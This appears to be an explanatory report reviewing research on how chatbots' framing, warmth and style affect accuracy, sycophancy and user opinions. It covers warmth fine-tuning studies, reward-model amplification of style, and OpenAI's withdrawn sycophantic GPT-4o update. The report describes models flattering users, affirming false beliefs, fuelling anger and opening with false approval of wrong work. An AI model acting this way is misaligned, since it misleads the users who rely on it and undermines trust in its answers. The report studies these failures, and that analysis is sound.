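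By this measure, people framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded these rates. Fine-tuning models on examples of the human summaries lowered their rates by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that how much a model frames depends partly on the writing it is trained to imitate.

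The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the numbers. Pastorino and Moosavi based the adjustment on AI-written summaries but also applied it to human ones, where the voting models may make different mistakes. Framed texts were also longer (147 words on average, against 83), so some systems may have framed more simply because they wrote more.

### Summaries that change the tone of their source

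*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary changes the tone of its source. GPT-4o-mini classified news interviews, Amazon reviews and their AI summaries as positive, neutral or negative. In the first version of the study, the summary's label differed from the source's in about 22% of cases. A later version with more models found 26.5%, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Some of these differences could be classifier errors.

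In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5's summaries of Amazon reviews were more positive than the original review in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. For all four models, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These results don't show a general positive shift, although the university's article says that chatbots introduce a positive framing and so make people more likely to buy products.

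For the purchasing experiment, the researchers picked reviews whose summaries had dramatically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive, and showed 70 people either the original reviews or the summaries. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. But in the first version of the study, only 1.4 to 2.2% of the Amazon summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. So the experiment shows that an extreme change of tone can affect what people say they would buy, though it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary summary.

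Hotel reviews may be different. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries made reviews sound more positive on average, particularly for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Softening criticism of bad hotels removes a warning when customers most need it, whereas softening criticism of good hotels might have little effect on their choice.

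Summaries can also change emphasis without changing tone. The published version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) reports that about 10% of outputs gave disproportionate weight to the beginning of the source. If a review starts with praise and ends with a serious fault, such a summary could leave out the fault. But writers often put their main point first, so a summary that resembles the beginning isn't necessarily bad.

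The researchers tried 18 ways to reduce such problems. Some helped particular models with particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Most of the models in these studies are small or outdated, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### Opinions can change while trust stays the same

A frame can affect whether someone believes a fact, what they think about the issue, or how much they trust the source. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured the last two in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, the page had the same 12 results: four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the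 harms.

The table shows how the summaries changed people's views compared with the search results alone. The scales have six points, and positive numbers mean a more favourable view. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38* | −0.40* |
| Intention to use or consume | +0.15 | −0.35* |
| Policy views | +0.06 | −0.34* |

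The two kinds of summary moved attitudes in opposite directions, even though both contained only information already on the page. On any one topic, at most one of them can have brought the average reader closer to the view that the evidence supports, yet people trusted both about equally. They rated the harms summary as somewhat more useful, perhaps because a warning seems more candid than praise.

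Summaries of harms appear to have influenced intentions and policy views more than summaries of benefits, but the differences were not significant. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle increased only its effect on attitudes. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, who would also find it hardest to notice what the summaries left out.

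Repetition, as well as emphasis, could explain the result, because the summary repeated claims from the search results and repeating a claim can make it more believable. The experiment also had no balanced summary to compare with the one-sided ones. Some of the health claims were wrong, so it didn't test only accurate information. The researchers didn't ask whether people believed each claim, so the results can't show whether the summaries made the claims more credible or just made people give them more weight.

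Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested factually accurate summaries of two events in US history, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The 1,912 participants read text from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote with its default framing, a liberal one or a conservative one. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

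| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, but the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

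The default version matters most for everyday use, because nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side, but the evidence for its effect is the weakest. When the researchers divided readers by ideology, the default version had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the baseline, and Wikipedia has its own framing. The result shows that GPT-4o's account left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but not which account was fairer. A government that demands political neutrality from AI would need another standard to judge fairness.

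In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, co-author Daniel Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That would require the framing to lean the same way across many topics and its effects to last. There is some evidence of a consistent lean, because GPT-4o also tended to frame a range of similar historical events in a liberal way. The experiment didn't test whether the effects last, because participants gave their opinions right after reading.

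## Tests of whether a model's tone can be changed without changing its accuracy

Researchers can change an answer's tone while keeping its facts fixed by rewriting it after the model has finished, as Yazan and colleagues did in their experiment on warmth. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot has to change the model or its instructions, and the model then writes entirely new answers. These may not be as accurate as the old ones would have been, so changing the tone could also change the chatbot's error rate.

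### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this assumption as follows:

1. They took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot answers, from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users had donated.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy.
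3. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.
4. They put the same questions to the original and the warm version of each model. The questions came from four sets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo), and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

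Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the model and the question set.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

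When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points when the user stated no belief. The false belief therefore added about 3.4 points, so most of the 11-point gap isn't sycophancy.

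The earlier version also gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose after warmth training.

| | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
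| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Warmth training made every model less accurate, but by very different amounts. When users expressed sadness, the accuracy gap widened for three models and narrowed for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The finding that sadness widens the gap is therefore much less general than the finding that warmth training raises errors, and it did not hold for the most accurate model in the study.

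Some errors look like reluctance to contradict anyone. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the study's press release, reports that a warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions" when asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. Other errors had nothing to do with sparing the user's feelings. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

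### "10 to 30 points" and "30% less accurate"

Errors rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points; the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes the worst cases. The earlier version compares the five models in 18 situations each, averaging over the four question sets. The rise reached 10 points in only about a third of these comparisons, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The largest averaged rise was 27.5 points, though the rise may have been larger on a single question set. GPT-4o's rise was never much above 8 points.

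News reports then turned percentage points into percentages. The press release says at the top that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and further down that they made 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. An Oxford Internet Institute list of press coverage shows that the *Telegraph* repeated the first version. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* correctly gives the range in percentage points. These descriptions aren't interchangeable, as two cases calculated from the earlier version's figures show:

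| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop | Relative fall in accuracy | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model average, question alone | 81.3% | 74.6% | 6.8 points | 8% | 36% |
| Qwen-32b, sad user with false belief | 76.8% | 49.3% | 27.5 points | 36% | 119% |

In ordinary use, when users expressed neither sadness nor false beliefs, warmth training produced roughly one extra wrong answer for every 15 questions. The phrase "30% less accurate" greatly exaggerates this typical loss, and "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" understates it. Ibrahim and colleagues also report an average relative rise in errors of 60%. This is higher than the 36% in the table because they calculated the rise for each question set separately, and sets with few errors to begin with, such as Disinfo, had the largest relative rises.

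The claim that warm models were "about 40% more likely" to affirm false beliefs also seems to describe a relative increase. When the user stated a false belief and nothing else, the average error rate rose from about 24% to 32%.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The scores rule out a general loss of knowledge or reasoning in the larger models. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem.

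Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length, so length explains little of the effect.

As the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the answers rewritten in a cold style instead of a warm one. Changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. For these three models, neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning in general can explain the accuracy lost after warm training.

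It is harder to conclude that warmth alone explains the loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. Their instructions asked for cold answers that were concise and focused on information, which might improve accuracy by itself. In the earlier version, Llama-70b's error rate was 4 to 8 points lower after cold training than before it. The cold test also left out Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on unaltered questions. It used a lower learning rate for GPT-4o, so each training example changed that model less.

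The warm rewrites may also have changed the content, and the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a check on 15,705 pieces of advice rewritten under instructions to change the register but keep the verdict, stance, certainty and depth. Only 36.5% kept the original persona. Of the "stoic" pieces, 38% turned into "healer" pieces, and the median length rose from 51 words to 116. If GPT-4o made similar changes, the warm models learned from examples that were softer in substance as well as in style. That would weaken the claim that warmth itself causes errors, but a developer who used the same method would still get a less accurate model.

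Finally, the researchers told unmodified models to be warm, to test whether accuracy falls only with fine-tuning. The effect depended on the model, and the instruction did not always reduce accuracy. In the earlier version, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points when the user stated no belief and by 6 to 12 when the user stated a false one. Llama-70b was at least as accurate as without the instruction in all nine situations without a false belief, and 4.4 points more accurate on unaltered questions. When the user stated a false belief, its results ranged from 3.7 points worse to 1.4 points better.

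The scoring may have exaggerated the gap for the Llama models, because the researchers left refusals out of every set except Disinfo. The original Llama-70b declined about 4.5% of the medical questions and the warm version 0.4%. If the original mainly declined questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out makes it look more accurate than it was. The other three models rarely refused medical questions in either version, so leaving out refusals can't explain their losses.

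### How far the result reaches

All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The analysis covers more than 400,000 answers, so the averages for these models are precise, but five models are a small sample for predicting how others would behave.

The researchers also did the fine-tuning themselves. Large companies don't publish their full methods, which may balance warmth and accuracy better than simply training a model to imitate 1,617 conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that many makers of companionship and counselling apps will keep using methods like the study's, and the results apply most directly to those products. The researchers consider their estimate conservative in one respect, because they trained the models on varied conversations rather than intimate ones. But messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare.

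The study had no human participants, so it measured how often answers were wrong, not how many people they misled. The error rate could understate the harm if warm wording also makes people more likely to agree with an answer.

### Whether the training data did the damage

The most direct challenge to the study comes from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026). In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they added a control that the study lacked by fine-tuning models on original ShareGPT answers. They fine-tuned other versions on warm rewrites of the same answers, or on rewrites whose tone depended on the topic. They used 15,870 conversations and three models of about 8 billion parameters, all much smaller than Llama-70b.

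The table averages the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

| | Unrewritten answers | Warm rewrites | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

Training on unrewritten answers lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the ShareGPT conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth, caused most of the drop. Their figures support that conclusion for these models and tests.

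The figures don't overturn the Oxford result, for three reasons. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations as the Oxford study, which gave the models more chance to pick up the weaknesses of old ChatGPT answers. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found little harm on a multiple-choice test either. Finally, their sycophancy test could barely detect a change for the worse, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time.

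The two studies are compatible. Training on a large body of old answers may harm small models regardless of tone, while a smaller amount of warmth training makes larger models less accurate in free conversation. To settle this, researchers would need to train the same large models on warm, cold and unrewritten answers and test them all with free-text questions.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

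Shi and colleagues next tried to make answers warmer without losing accuracy. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as their tests. They made one version in which every answer was warm, and another in which answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

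Even the uniformly warm version now lost only about half a point on average across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But it did worse on MASK, an honesty test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives otherwise. Its honesty scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the tone was matched to the topic, scores fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen. MASK has only 125 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, but all three models scored better with the tone matched to the topic than with uniform warmth.

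The training also added less warmth. On a test of counselling answers, the uniformly warm version raised Llama's score from 3.47 to 3.61, whereas warm ShareGPT training had raised it to 4.28. Qwen's score fell. Scores on other measures of empathy mostly rose, but part of the accuracy loss may have disappeared because the models' manner changed less. Many of the training examples also came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the models had practice that a developer can't provide for everything users might ask.

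In one preliminary run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Shi and colleagues found that directly rewarding empathy raised it but reduced factual recall and honesty.

Instructions that limit where warmth applies seem more promising. With GPT-4o-mini, the warm instructions from the Oxford study cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested and kept the mathematics score within about a point of the baseline. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the Oxford instructions raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% and cut the medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. Developers can't assume that an instruction that preserves accuracy for one model or task will do so for another.

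Results for sycophancy vary in the same way. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports on 13 small models told to play characters of varying agreeableness. More agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic in nine models but not in the other four. One of those four, GPT-OSS 20B, showed a moderate negative relationship between agreeableness and sycophancy.

### Separating warmth from sycophancy inside a model

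Another approach, *activation steering*, alters a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers record the numbers inside the model when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, and treat the difference as a direction. They can then strengthen the trait by shifting the model's activity along that direction, or weaken it by shifting the activity the opposite way. If two traits have similar directions, changing one also changes the other.

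Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested whether tone can be changed without changing accuracy, using warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2, a 2023 model. They scored each trait by how often the model preferred the answer showing that trait over an alternative.

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
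| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth. The new method transforms the warmth and sycophancy directions so that a change along one leaves the other's coordinate unchanged. It recovered about a third of the lost warmth without adding sycophancy, but the model still ended up much less warm than it began, so the traits were only partly separable. Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise.

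*FIGS* (2026) found a similar link in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but in seven of the eight it also significantly increased the number of conversations in which the model failed to offer validation that the user's situation called for. In a smaller test with four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two. The study changed only the instructions, without retraining the models, and it measured sycophancy rather than factual errors.

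## What developers tune, and why

A developer can give a model a distinct tone and style without intending to. In preference training, raters usually compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. They judge each answer as a whole, so their choices reflect both its content and its style. If they slightly favour friendly, long or confident answers, the model learns to write such answers, even if nobody told the raters to consider tone.

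The developer may not know exactly what the model has learned. In August 2024, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* a version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". It said that it would like to explain exactly how the new answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

### From a slight preference to a consistent tone

Developers often describe raters' choices with the *Bradley–Terry formula*. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on *d*, A's score minus B's:

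P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance. To use the formula in training, developers build a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, and adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

The difference in scores can be split into substance and style:

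*d* = *q* + *g* × *z*

Here *q* is the difference in quality, *z* is the difference in some feature of style, such as length, and *g* is the weight raters give that feature. Suppose two answers are equally good, so *q* is 0, and style gives A an advantage of 0.25. A's chance of winning is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 56%. Real effects can be about this large. On Compar:IA, for example, the link between bold type and winning votes corresponds to a style advantage of 0.17.

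An advantage of six points sounds harmless, but training can magnify it. Developers typically reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the model that best balances the two chooses between A and B with these odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(*d* ÷ *k*)

where *k* is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to write either answer, *d* is 0.25 and *k* is 0.1, the new odds are about 12 to 1. Raters preferred A's style in 56% of comparisons, and the model now uses it 92% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this ideal balance, and the value of *k* is invented, but the direction is general. A model trained hard on a weak preference ends up with a strong habit.

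Style can also lead raters to prefer a wrong answer when they miss its error. Suppose that raters always reject an answer if they notice an error in it, and otherwise choose by style alone. With a style advantage of 0.25, the wrong answer wins more than half the time only if raters catch fewer than 11% of errors. With an advantage of 1, that threshold rises to 32%. Raters will probably catch a much larger share of errors in school arithmetic, but they may not on hard medical questions.

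Using AI judges does not remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. Developers therefore combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules and whether users like the answers. The weights OpenAI gives these signals help determine the model's tone, even if nobody chooses them with tone in mind.

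### Style and substance in user votes

The best-known public record of people's preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for one. It had collected more than 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena*. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model, rather than each answer, and ranks the models by score.

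In August 2024, many users found the Chatbot Arena ranking odd because GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested whether style explained this. They added terms to the scoring formula for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, then estimated the effects of style and the models' scores together.

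For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A gap of 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) is therefore a 2% difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a 33% difference between answers of 20 and 40.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

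All these models are now obsolete, but the analysis still shows that a developer could have climbed the ranking without making its model more accurate. It doesn't show how much of the advantage of long answers was undeserved. A longer answer to a reasoning problem may include the steps that make it correct, so adjusting for length can remove some real quality along with the padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hoped to run randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

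The adjusted scores also reflected more than substance. Whatever the four features missed stayed in the model's score, so in the 2024 analysis a flattering or confident tone still counted as quality. A follow-up by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, addressed part of this by also controlling for the number of emojis and the positivity of the wording. They had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The site, now called Arena, announced that it would apply these controls to every category of its leaderboard, but cautioned that positive answers might actually be better.

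However the votes are adjusted, they can't show what voters believe, because someone may vote for a lively answer and still doubt it. To find out whether a style misleads people, the site would have to ask voters how likely each answer was to be right and check their estimates on questions with known answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Its two published accounts of the incident are together the most detailed public description of how a developer accidentally changed a chatbot's tone.

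OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, the company mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

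The problem went beyond compliments. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

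An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the primary signal and gains 0.5 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total reward, flattery changes the total by

0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.06,

so training discourages it. If the share rises to 40%, the total becomes

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02,

and training encourages it. A modest change in weights has reversed the direction in which training pushes the model, and further training can then turn a tiny advantage into a habit.

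OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time. It said that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's account of the testing is more reliable, because the company was describing its own decisions. The model generally did well in the company's standard behaviour tests. In an *A/B test*, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong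 call".

These tests failed predictably. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will score better on a test of whether they like it, however many people take part. There were few experts and their objection was vague, but they were the only part of the process that did not depend on users' approval.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results looked good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The focus on long-term satisfaction may help if users eventually tire of flattery, but it would not help much if they keep enjoying it or never discover which answers were wrong.

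In the first account, OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". The company gave no measurements to support this, and the experiments on warmth suggest a smaller effect on stated trust, at least once a chatbot is already fairly friendly.

### Later changes to ChatGPT's manner

OpenAI has adjusted ChatGPT's tone and layout many times, before and after that episode. The table lists some of these changes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes*.

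| Date | Model | Change announced |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | More emojis |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o | Fewer emojis, simpler formatting, slightly shorter answers |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Supportive and grounding language for people in distress |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, with the most important information first |
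| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overlong answers and bullet points |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better conversations about decisions, advice and shopping |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 | Charts, diagrams and interactive tools within answers |

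OpenAI sometimes reversed course quickly. It announced more emojis in January 2025 and fewer two months later. In 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and then, 19 days later, more measured. A model can be both, but the pace of the changes suggests that OpenAI was responding to reactions more than working towards a fixed idea of the right tone. The notes describe what OpenAI intended or noticed, but not whether any of these changes made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

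OpenAI's update of 3 March 2026 is the most important for that question. OpenAI said it was concerned that caveats and similar phrases interrupted the flow of conversation. It had also said that it wanted this model to feel less "cringe" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It reduced overly declarative phrasing too, so it wasn't simply making the model sound surer. The update's effect depends on whether it removed routine caveats or ones that marked real uncertainty. OpenAI did not publish figures on whether the remaining caveats appeared mainly in wrong answers.

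The next default model changed in both style and accuracy. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised shorter answers with fewer gratuitous emojis, while "keeping the warmth and personality that makes ChatGPT enjoyable to use". It also reported that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. If users trusted the new model more, they may have had good reason to, but nobody could tell from ordinary usage how much of the added trust came from its style.

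An example in the same announcement shows that an answer can still open with a confident error and end correctly. A user submits a piece of algebra and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.5 Instant begins "Yes - this is correct" and praises the individual steps. It then substitutes the solution into the equation, finds that it doesn't work, identifies the user's mistake and solves the problem correctly. OpenAI presents this as an improvement over the older model, which also began by approving the work but ended with a wrong conclusion. The newer model's answer is more accurate, but a student who read only the first line would have left believing that their wrong solution was correct.

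### "More fun to talk to"

In June 2026, OpenAI announced on X that it had made GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to", as Android Authority reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*. The release notes mostly describe improvements other than the change of tone this phrase suggests. The model was supposed to identify the goal behind a question, remember context across several messages, meet every requirement of a complex request and explain why a recommendation suited the user. OpenAI also promised more "tasteful" answers with less standardised formatting.

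One of the changes is that when users push back on an answer, the model should adapt "instead of repeating its original approach". This helps if the user has corrected an error or added a requirement, but if the original answer was right, giving way would be sycophancy and could mislead the user. A useful test would have people object to both right and wrong answers and count how often the model changed its answer in each case. OpenAI's announcement gives no such figures.

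### Interactive answers

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 with what it calls Intelligent UI. ChatGPT can now build an answer from text, pictures and interactive elements such as calculators, and it chooses the format unless the user specifies one. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, ChatGPT answered a question about assembling a seven-speed bicycle with a labelled breakdown that had buttons for learning about each part. In the other, it planned a lamb roast and included a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the number of guests changed.

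Interactive elements can make an answer easier to check. A reader who changes the number of guests in a recipe and gets an absurd amount of salt has found an error they would have missed in a fixed version. But a polished diagram might also make a wrong answer seem more credible, and the earlier experiments on layout offer little guidance on this.

GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. This saves time, but someone might read an early conclusion, stop there and miss a later correction, as in the algebra example. OpenAI could reduce this risk by marking early conclusions as provisional.

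### Letting users choose

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and promised to offer several personalities. By January 2026, users could choose a base style and tone in their settings and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use.

This gives users more control over how pleasant or brisk the chatbot is than over whether its tone fits the evidence. People know whether they like emojis, but they are poor judges of what helps them spot errors, as Palod and colleagues found for explanations.

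The default also remains important because many people never change it. Android Authority makes this point about the choice of model, and it probably applies to tone too. OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model and the "daily driver" for hundreds of millions of people. Even a slight change in its default tone would affect far more answers than a menu of alternatives that only some users open.

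### What the companies' published rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. Because the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, its rules are good evidence of what OpenAI wants but weak evidence of what ChatGPT does. For example, the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

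In the first version of its Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty, assume an objective point of view, avoid trying to change anyone's mind, and be "thorough but efficient". In the February 2025 version, it described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and lower-level rules give way more easily to other instructions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version put the rules against lying and sycophancy and the rule to assume an objective point of view at the user level. "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the lowest level. A company that built a product on the model could therefore ask for answers without caveats more easily than it could remove a safety rule. Leaving out caveats makes sense for a program that needs a one-word reply, but less sense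 for an app that gives health advice.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since:

- In September 2025, it expanded the principles for the default personality and clarified a section called "Seek the truth together".
- In October 2025, it added guidance for users who show signs of delusion or mania. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. A new section discouraged language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot.
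- In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The October guidance resembles the instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts, which Shi and colleagues tested as a way to limit the errors that warmth can cause.

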